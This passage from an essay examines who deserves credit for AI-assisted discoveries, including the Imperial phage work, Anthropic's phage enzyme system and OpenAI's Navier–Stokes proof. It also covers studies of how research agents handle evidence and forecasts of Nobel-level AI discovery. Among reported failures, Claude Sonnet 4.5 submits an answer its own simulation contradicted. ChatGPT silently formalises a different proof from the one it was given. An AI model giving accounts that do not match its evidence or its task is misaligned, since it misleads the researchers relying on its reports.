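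Whether anyone will pay for this checking depends on incentives. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026) that universities judge researchers by publication counts and grants because these are easy to measure. A failed replication counts for little by those measures. Giving negative results equal credit worked among the alphaXiv agents, but changing what universities reward would be harder. Checks in laboratory science also remain expensive. An agent could recheck the biologist's growth curves in a few minutes, but replicating her result would mean growing the yeast again.

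## Who gets the credit in disputed AI discoveries

Replicating a result can show that it is true, but not who deserves credit for it. Crediting someone with a discovery means claiming that nobody would have made it without the steps they supplied. This definition fails when two groups find the same thing independently. Each would have made the discovery without the other, so neither would get credit. It works better to assume there was no rival group and then apply the delay test, which removes the AI system, and the walk-away test, which removes the people.

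This remedy depends on the two groups having worked independently. That has become hard to establish because scientists now type unpublished drafts into AI products whose makers also announce discoveries.

### How bacteria share DNA

In 2025 a group at Imperial College London had an unpublished explanation of how DNA passes between species of bacteria, based on years of experiments. Zhang reports that the group withheld its results from Google's Co-Scientist, which worked only from public papers and data. After about two days, the system produced an explanation that largely matched the group's.

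Press reports the same year said that the key clue was already public. In 2023 the group had published a paper showing that certain pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage uses its tail to get DNA into a cell, so the remaining step was to propose that these pieces could use tails from phages that infect other species. If these reports are right, Co-Scientist took a short step from a strong clue. The step may still not have been obvious, since the group had not taken it in its own 2023 paper.

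Co-Scientist did not speed up this discovery, because the group had already made it. Without the group, the system would have supplied a hypothesis but none of the experiments. The microbiologist Tiago Costa compared discovery to a 100-metre race that scientists with an AI assistant can start at the 30-metre mark. Taken literally, that head start would make discovery about 1.4 times as fast. This may overstate the speedup, because the group already knew which explanation was right, while a newcomer would have had to choose what to test from a ranked list.

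People also supplied the question, and people who know the answer can reveal part of it in how they ask. Asking why the same piece of DNA turns up in many species, for example, points to movement between species. A cleaner test would use a question written by someone who had not seen the results. The Imperial group deserves the credit for the discovery, and Co-Scientist deserves credit for a good hypothesis that came too late to contribute to it.

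### An enzyme system in viruses

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual genetic system in phages. The agents had searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make matching DNA from RNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in about 21 hours. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that one agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, so the system might be useful for gene editing, but nobody has shown what it does.

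Anthropic claimed that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing covering them. He had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes.

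Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see those transcripts. It acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but says Claude's contribution was the repeating pattern. Mestre says his group had found the pattern too, more than a year earlier. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so the enzymes may have been public by 2025, though not necessarily the pattern.

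Science would have lost little except an earlier announcement if Anthropic had not done this work, because Mestre's group already had the result. The bioengineer Seth Shipman also said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Setting aside Mestre's work, Claude's agents would deserve substantial credit, provided that nothing from his drafts had reached the model.

Mestre's reasons for suspicion are weak on their own. He doubts that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly, but 950 agents working for 21 hours adds up to about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. He was also struck that both groups had used the same 2022 data on the RNA in an infected microbe, but those data were available to anyone studying these viruses, and he accepts that "coincidences happen". There is no direct evidence that his work influenced the model.

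An outsider could look for such evidence by turning off the model's search tools and asking about details that appear only in Mestre's drafts. Correct answers would be hard to explain unless the model had trained on the drafts, but wrong answers would be weaker evidence that it had not, because a model may learn from a text without being able to repeat its details.

Claude gets more credit under the walk-away test than under the delay test. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes, supplied five examples, asked for "interesting new examples" and later did the laboratory experiments. The agents wrote their own search software and decided which oddity was worth pursuing. Judging what is interesting within a family of enzymes is a smaller version of the mid-sized choices that separate King's Level 3 from Level 4. But Anthropic's report omitted the exact prompts, so readers cannot tell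 how much guidance the agents had about what to look for.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's dispute concerns a much more important result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* and pressure *p* of a fluid change over time:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = νΔ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid does not compress. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can break down. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, while C and D are that a smooth start and a smooth force can lead to a breakdown.

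OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and in the companion *Part II*, give a more readable version of the argument. If the breakdown happens at time 1, the top speed near the end is at least a constant times

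(1 − *t*)^(−(1+δ)/2)

where δ is less than 1/200. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, this bound rises about tenfold. The spinning core becomes about ten times narrower and shorter, so its volume falls about a thousandfold. Its energy, which depends on volume times speed squared, therefore falls about tenfold, and the total stays finite.

People chose the problem. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set agents running a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes statement. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, the case of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) with no outside force.

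The researchers then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, switched to a further-trained model, and used Codex to pass useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous and as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions fit. By OpenAI's account, the insights that staff passed on came from the agents. But the tool picture leaves it to people to decide which problem looks promising and to move resources to it. Nobody knows whether the agents would have succeeded if the staff had stopped intervening on 1 September. Rerunning the system from the first prompts could test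 this, but only OpenAI has the model.

### How much the proof owed to other mathematicians

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used LLMs to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. According to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and then adopted their method for the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck denied this, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

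OpenAI may have benefited from the pair's work without seeing any of it. Mathematicians normally have to guess whether a famous problem is within reach, but they can infer that it is from a rumour that someone has solved it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes Sam Altman as explaining, "We were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI also cites its model's sudden improvement as a reason for the effort, so it might have tried the problem soon anyway.

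The second possible influence is training data. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says nobody looked up specific user data. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Any such help could have been too slight to matter. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

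Earlier published work made a clearer contribution. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach of using an outside force to produce breakdowns, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy. OpenAI stresses that its proofs differ significantly from Alpöge and Buckmaster's.

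Lei and Ren's account makes these positions compatible. The earlier constructions amplify finer and finer layers of oscillation, each using the flow built so far. OpenAI's construction starts with a collapsing vortex that nearly satisfies the equations but lacks some of the momentum transport it needs. Small, rapidly oscillating pulses supply the missing transport, and repeated corrections reduce the remaining error to a smooth force. OpenAI's system therefore seems to deserve credit for a new mechanism within a strategy that people had devised.

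The result of the delay test depends on whether we remove all AI or only OpenAI's system. Without any AI, the question might have stayed open for many more years, since it had already been open for about 90. Without OpenAI's system, it might have stayed open only a few months longer. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. If it holds up, they could probably have solved the forced problem soon anyway, although by November they could have learned from OpenAI's proof.

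### What the computer checked

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify it. The verification makes the theorem very likely to be true, but it is weaker evidence about the accompanying paper.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a simple theorem to show that Lean can accept a proof even when the argument it was meant to formalise is wrong. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT a proof based on the incorrect factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

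Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One step in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker by a slightly different calculation. Another bound and its proof also differ between the two versions. They claim that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

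Lei and Ren's papers are better evidence for the written argument because they rebuild it in detail and simplify parts of it. Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original contribution, though they introduce a new model to explain the vortex's core. Their papers are preprints, so other specialists still need to check the rebuilt argument.

In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved that solutions sharing key properties with OpenAI's cannot break down if the force is analytic in space, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. This does not contradict OpenAI's theorem, because a smooth force need not be analytic. But a force of zero is analytic, so this kind of breakdown cannot happen without an external force. The unforced question therefore needs a different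 construction, such as the one Alpöge and Buckmaster now claim to have.

### Later claims and unknown failures

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released its model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to sweep through every direction, and the model's disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third result solved part of another Millennium problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent.

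OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the Yang–Mills result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code states the right problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published the roughly million-line code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". The second part of the problem, the mass gap, remains open.

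The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof mostly needed skilled labour, which OpenAI's model supplied. By the delay test, the model made a large difference, because there weren't ten such mathematicians and decades passed without a proof. This also fits the pattern in the Navier–Stokes case, where people had supplied the strategy.

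In October OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its unreleased model. The count is weak evidence of the model's ability unless we also know the number of attempts. Epoch AI reported both figures for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 3 per cent, on a fixed budget. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 per cent. At 3 per cent, producing 722 solutions would take about 24,500 attempts. OpenAI's model is more capable than Astra and may have had easier problems, so it could have needed far fewer.

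OpenAI disclosed some of the resources its September effort used. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) across all the problems, including about 130 billion for solving Navier–Stokes. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI's post describes only one other success, the Euler result.

### What a discovery claim should disclose

These disputes lasted because outsiders lacked the facts they needed to apply the two tests. Five kinds of disclosure would supply most of them.

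| Disclosure | What it shows | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, with dates | Who chose the question, and how often people steered | OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through |
| Data supplied, including training data | Whether the system already had part of the answer | Mestre's drafts in Claude and Buckmaster's in Codex |
| Failed runs | How often the system succeeds | The 66 Erdős problems that Astra did not solve |
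| Human selection among outputs | Who recognised the result | The enzymes that made Anthropic's final list |
| Prior work | How soon others would have made the discovery | The Imperial group's 2023 paper |

Companies could easily publish prompts and failed runs, since their systems already log them. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts, and publishing them would let everyone else judge too. Readers are less likely to notice when an account leaves out human selection. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's search yielded 3,500 enzymes, which were narrowed to a shortlist of 20, but does not make clear whether agents or scientists chose the 20. If scientists did, they supplied much of the judgement about what was interesting.

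Alpöge gave an unusually clear account of who did what in a more recent proof. On 20 November he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admits he is not yet an expert in those parts. Both supplied necessary steps, so both deserve credit if the proof is right.

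It is unclear whether anyone outside has fully checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified it, while the newspaper's other article says that no outsider has reported confirming that the code states the real problem. The articles may describe different checks, since Lean can accept a proof even when the code states the wrong problem.

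A company cannot cite unpublished work it has never seen. Scientists can protect themselves by publishing a hash of each draft, a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. If a dispute arises, they can release the draft so that anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the draft existed when the hash was published. A dated hash would have proved that Mestre knew about the repeating pattern before Anthropic announced it. It could not have shown whether the model learned of the pattern from him, which only someone with access to the training data could check.

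## Whether better models will close the remaining gap

In the disputed discoveries, people supplied something the AI systems did not, such as the family of enzymes to search or the strategy behind a proof. Bisht and colleagues argue that this dependence comes from how developers build and train AI systems, so it will not disappear just because models get bigger. They do not claim that autonomous AI scientists are impossible, and they limit their argument to the natural sciences, excluding mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds.

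### Four premises about battery materials

Their running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that would carry lithium ions through a battery in place of the usual liquid. It has to conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. No single number that is easy to compute measures all three.

The argument starts with the choice of problem. A generative model such as MatterGen can propose materials that meet a stated target, but chemists have to decide whether conductivity, stability or manufacturing currently holds batteries back. Bisht and colleagues think AI makes that decision worse, because researchers who use it drift towards whatever is easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what it can, ignores the rest, and eventually assumes the rest does not matter. Their main evidence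 is that papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics.

This premise is about how tools influence people, so it has less bearing on whether an agent could learn to choose problems. Most research agents leave people to set the goal, but developers designed them that way. Bisht and colleagues themselves suggest that models could learn scientific judgement from public reviews of grant proposals, which record what experts thought of an idea before anyone knew how it would turn out.

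The next premise is that published papers leave out much of what experimenters know. An experienced chemist can see that a curve has the wrong shape, or know that a published recipe tends to produce impurities, and never write it down. Groups also abandon whole families of materials without reporting it, so a model trained on their papers gets no information about those attempts.

The evidence for this is good, but it also suggests a remedy. Bisht and colleagues cite Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022), who trained models on between 37,000 and 190,000 published reactions of each type. The models' predictions were off by 15 per cent or more on average, compared with about 5 per cent for models trained on systematically varied experiments. For one type of reaction, chemists had used the same reagent in almost 45,000 of 75,600 records. But a few thousand varied examples substantially improved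 the predictions. Bisht and colleagues also cite Toniato and colleagues (2025), who used 22 successful reactions and 748 artificially generated failures to raise a model's accuracy from 52.9 to 58.6 per cent. In both cases, a modest amount of the right data helped where more papers would not have helped much. A company with its own robots could produce such data.

The third premise concerns training on human preferences. After a model has learned from text, developers usually adjust it towards the answers human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ones. Kirk and colleagues (2023) showed that this training reduces the variety of a model's output. In the battery example, a model might keep recommending the two or three families of electrolytes that most researchers already study.

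Finally, physical tests are slow, and their results rarely correct the model that made the prediction. If a material conducts worse than predicted, a chemist may conclude that the assumed mechanism of ion movement is wrong, whereas an agent rewarded for matching simulation to experiment may just drop the material. Bisht and colleagues say that current agents have no way to feed physical results back into the computational models. Eve does have a way, but its statistical model doesn't explain why a compound works.

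They conclude from these premises that scale and scaffolds will not be enough. A larger model trained on the same papers and the same raters' preferences would probably produce the same ideas and express them more fluently. A search tool cannot retrieve what nobody wrote down, and a critic agent can only choose among ideas the underlying model has already produced.

This is a strong argument against simply making models bigger, but a weaker one against better models in general, because developers also change how they train them. Bisht and colleagues propose remedies that would themselves produce better models, such as using physics simulators to check a model's answers during training and adjusting models to match the full range of raters' opinions instead of the average.

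### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues tested the premise about narrow ideas on 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They gave each model the full text of 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 papers from PLOS Biology. Each model proposed a new hypothesis extending each paper, ten times from scratch. In a second task, the models read only a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the researchers expected the responses to agree.

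They used another model to turn each hypothesis into a list of numbers, *a* or *b*, and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Two hypotheses with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score much lower. The researchers also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For ten hypotheses, it starts from the 10-by-10 table of their similarities, divides every entry by 10, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the variation is spread across independent directions:

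Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A set of ten identical hypotheses scores 1, and a set of ten completely unrelated ones scores 10. A set with five copies of one hypothesis and five of an unrelated one scores 2.

| Measure | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of new hypotheses: same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of new hypotheses: different providers, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
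| Similarity of new hypotheses: different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Similarity when the task has a right answer: different providers | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Distinct ideas among ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas among ten from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas among ten about different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model. Consulting ten models instead of one yields only about 20 to 25% more distinct ideas.

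The Vendi scores add little to the similarity figures because they can be roughly calculated from them. Ten hypotheses that were all 0.72 similar to one another would have a Vendi score of about 3.1, and at 0.64 the score would be about 3.8. Both are close to the reported scores.

The experiment has no human baseline. The researchers compared the models' ideas with hypotheses about ten different papers, but nobody would expect ideas for extending a single paper to range so widely. The prompt also asked for a hypothesis grounded in a gap or open question that the paper identified, which would push any reader towards the same few suggestions. If ten scientists given the same instructions also produced about 3.5 distinct ideas, the models would be no narrower than people, and if they produced five, the premise would have strong support.

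Other comparisons with people are indirect. Emami and colleagues cite a study in which college admissions essays written by GPT-4 were collectively less novel than those written by people, but that is an old model and a different kind of writing. Bisht and colleagues cite a creativity test in which leading LLMs scored below the average of the top half of human participants. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could score below it and still beat three quarters of the participants.

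The experiment also cannot show that preference training is the cause. The models learned from much of the same text, which could make their ideas similar even before preference training. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would separate the two explanations.

### What agents do with evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines the steps agents take to reach an answer. Krishnan and Jablonka worked on both this paper and the one by Bisht and colleagues, so the two are not independent. The team tested three models on eight kinds of task in more than 25,000 runs. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra, the kind of problem DENDRAL was built for. The agents followed established procedures well, but even the best one scored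 below 60 per cent on the hardest versions of two chemical identification tasks.

For a sample of the runs, an LLM labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence and so on, and recorded which steps drew on which. In 68 per cent of runs, the agent collected evidence it never used. In 26 per cent, it revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence. Only 7 per cent contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

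In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that a molecule was a certain ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted that ester as its final answer, attributing the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

The 68 per cent is a share of runs, not of evidence, so a run that used nine results and neglected a tenth would apparently count. The rate was 81 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, and 35 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Claude probably left more evidence unused because it made more tool calls and so collected more. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. This study has no human baseline either, and people also run tests whose results they never use.

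Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Such large differences suggest that the weakness is not permanent. They do not show that newer models are better at this, because gpt-oss-120b came out a year after the version of GPT-4o in the study. The study included no models released in 2026.

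Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines success. They measured each model's reasoning ability in each field with separate questions, then fitted a statistical model to the results. Of the variation in success that the statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent, the task and its difficulty for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

Bisht and colleagues cite this result as evidence that scaffolds cannot fix the problem. But it also gives reason to expect gains from better models, since the factor that mattered most is the one developers try to improve with each release. Ríos-García and colleagues do not expect these gains to come automatically, and say that reasoning itself must become a training target.

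The 1.5 per cent probably understates how much scaffolds can do. The team compared only two simple ones. In both, the model acts, reads the result and acts again, and the main difference is how it writes its commands. The team did not test scaffolds with separate planners, critics or teams of agents. On alphaXiv, the agents' overall advantage over human papers came entirely from a laboratory with a structured pipeline.

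Another experiment supports the team's view of scaffolds more directly. The team started agents partway through a successful run, so the early steps were already correct. On some routine procedures, one or two of these steps improved the results. On the identification tasks, the agents improved only when they started from a nearly finished run, so a good plan at the start would not have been enough.

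### Integration or redesign

King is more hopeful because he thinks the main job left is to combine components that already exist. That could be difficult even if each component works well. A ten-step study succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the system never detects a failure.

King's plan is similar to his opponents'. He does not think neural networks will be enough by themselves. He wants a system to keep a probability for each competing hypothesis, update it after every observation, and use logic software to check what the neural network proposes. Bisht and colleagues propose a lasting record of beliefs in which an anomaly can add a new hypothesis. King describes his plan as integration and they describe theirs as a change in basic design, but building either system would involve much the same work.

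Both could be wrong that an explicit model of the world is needed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that if LLM-based scientists succeed, this would suggest that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from language without one. The best evidence for this so far comes from mathematics and includes results that contradicted expert opinion.

### The cost of finding out that an idea is wrong

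Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. King reports that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The construction used an unexpected link to algebraic number theory. Outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and one of them, Tim Gowers, judged it worthy of the strongest journals.

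Mathematics shares some of the handicaps that Bisht and colleagues describe. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians who used GPT-5 Pro on other Erdős problems and found it too confident in existing methods, which did not surprise them because published mathematics rarely explains why an obvious approach fails. Yet a general-purpose model overturned a conjecture that experts had failed to refute. So missing records of failure and a preference for familiar ideas are not enough on their own to prevent a major result.

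The difference is probably how long each idea takes to check. Suppose training has reduced a model's chance of proposing the right idea to one in 10,000 per attempt. In 30,000 attempts, it has a 95 per cent chance of proposing the idea at least once. Software that checks each attempt in ten seconds could get through them all in three and a half days on one computer, but a single laboratory that needs a month for each check would take 2,500 years.

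| Work | How researchers check it | Typical time | What a failed check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof-checking software | Seconds | Which step is wrong |
| Machine-learning study | Running the code | Minutes to days | That this version did not work |
| Predicted crystal | Calculating its stability | Hours | That the estimate is unfavourable |
| New material | Trying to make it | Up to months | That the recipe, the prediction or the measurement may be wrong |

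The case for relying on better models is strongest for formal proofs, where a model can fail thousands of times and learn exactly why each time. Bisht and colleagues' argument is strongest for new materials. Machine learning falls between the two, and there it matters as much that results can be checked clearly as that they can be checked quickly. Anthropic's alignment agents did well when they had a score to improve, but the agents in the shadow evaluation did badly without one.

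Proofs that are easy to produce also cannot replace experiments. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a model of the world, but as King says, only observation can show that the model is accurate. Bisht and colleagues infer that AI would do most for science by making tests faster or more accurate. One example is software that simulates the forces between atoms almost as accurately as quantum calculations do, with far less computation. This supports the tool picture, but such tools would also help an autonomous scientist get answers sooner.

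### Would an AI system have discovered quasicrystals?

Bisht and colleagues give the discovery of quasicrystals as an example of what current systems would miss. In 1982 Dan Shechtman recorded a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, so it looked the same after a turn of 72 degrees. Crystallographers believed no crystal could produce such a pattern, because they assumed the atoms in a crystal repeat at regular intervals.

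They had a proof. If a rotation leaves a repeating lattice unchanged, it moves every lattice point onto another one. Written in terms of steps along the lattice, the rotation is therefore a table of whole numbers, and the sum of the table's diagonal must also be a whole number. For a rotation by an angle θ, that sum is

1 + 2 cos θ

Turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees give 2, 1, 0 and −1. A turn of 72 degrees gives about 1.62, so it is impossible. The proof is correct, but it applies only to arrangements that repeat. Shechtman's material was ordered but never repeated exactly. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the discovery.

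A model trained on the literature of 1982 would probably have dismissed the pattern because it contradicted nearly every text. Claude's treatment of the missing hydrogen atoms shows how this might happen. Bisht and colleagues also cite simulated discovery tasks by Amy Wenxuan Ding and Shibo Li (2025), in which LLMs could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

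But many human experts dismissed the pattern too. Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased, but reply that the fair comparison is with science as a whole, which corrects itself through criticism and replication. Their experiment on hypotheses matters most here, because science needed only one person to take the pattern seriously, and a thousand agents running on similar models might all discard it for the same reason. Judging how serious this risk is requires the missing human baseline, since crystallographers trained on the same textbooks were not very diverse either.

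Dismissing such a pattern is also usually right. Suppose one in 1,000 readings that contradict a well-tested law is a real discovery and the rest are mistakes. An agent that ignores them all will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and training that rewards accuracy would encourage this. Checking all 1,000 at a day each would take a laboratory nearly three years.

There was a fairly easy way to check Shechtman's result. Several ordinary crystals grown together at different angles can imitate five-fold symmetry, but if that were the explanation, examining smaller and smaller regions of the sample would eventually isolate one ordinary crystal. An agent controlling an electron microscope could run this test without any new theory, provided its instructions or training led it to pursue the anomaly. Explaining the result would have been harder, although Roger Penrose had already described non-repeating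 tilings with five-fold symmetry in the 1970s. An agent that connected those tilings to Shechtman's result would have linked separate bodies of work, as Swanson did with fish oil.

Asking a current model about Shechtman's pattern is not a useful test, because the answer is in its training data. Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before 1982 and give it the pattern and a simulated microscope. They could also put current agents in a simulated laboratory where one familiar law is false, and hide violations of that law among ordinary equipment faults. The useful measures would be how many real violations the agents pursue and how much laboratory time they spend on the faults.

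## What forecasts of Nobel-level AI discovery mean under each picture

A Nobel-level discovery is a finding comparable in importance to work that has won a Nobel Prize, whether or not it wins one. Shechtman found his five-fold pattern in 1982 but did not win the prize for it until 2011. Someone who forecast in 1982 that crystallographers would make a Nobel-level discovery that year would have been right, even though a prize for it by 2000 would have been a wrong prediction. People who forecast such discoveries by AI often leave unclear whether they mean the finding or the prize, and they seldom specify how much of the work the AI has to do.

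### The forecasts and their wording

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, set the best-known goal in 2016. His Nobel Turing Challenge invites researchers to build, by 2050, an AI system that can make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. King, who helps to organise the challenge, gave his own estimate in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, which Nature first published in October 2025. Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, which built Robin, also gave an estimate in that article.

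Metaculus combines its users' predictions on questions including *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) and *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which concerns the Millennium Prize Problems. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions such as *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts called LEAP, and *Wave 2* (2025) of that survey also covers the Millennium problems.

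| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano | 2016 | By 2050, a Nobel-worthy discovery made "fully or highly autonomously" | Autonomous scientist |
| Amodei | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, once powerful AI exists | Autonomous scientist |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | An AI "operating independently" solves a Millennium problem and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the solution: median December 2033 | Autonomous scientist |
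| LEAP experts | August to September 2025 | AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Either |
| Manifold traders | September 2025 | "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field" by 2030: 86% | Either |
| King | October 2025 | "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10" | Autonomous scientist |
| Rodriques | October 2025 | AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel "by 2030 at the latest" | Autonomous scientist |
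| Metaculus users | June 2026 | An AI wins a Nobel Prize: median June 2039 | Autonomous scientist, and a change in who can win |
| Levitt | July 2026 | "in less than 10 years, all experiments will be done automatically" | Tool |

Kitano's goal allows for a "fully or highly" autonomous system, which makes it easier to reach than it first appears. A highly autonomous system could work at King's Level 4, in a domain that people chose, and only a fully autonomous one would need Level 5. Press coverage blurs the forecasts further. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) opens with the claim that AI may soon make such a discovery without human intervention, then quotes King, without naming him, as saying it could take up to 50 years.

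Rodriques expects AI's role in science to grow in stages. AI now helps with particular tasks, next it will develop and evaluate its own hypotheses, and finally it will ask its own questions and run its own experiments with nobody involved. His date seems to refer to the final stage. He thinks a breakthrough is most likely in materials science or the treatment of diseases such as Alzheimer's. Clinical trials take so long that 2030 is very early for a proven treatment, so a medical discovery would have to count as Nobel-level before it had helped many patients.

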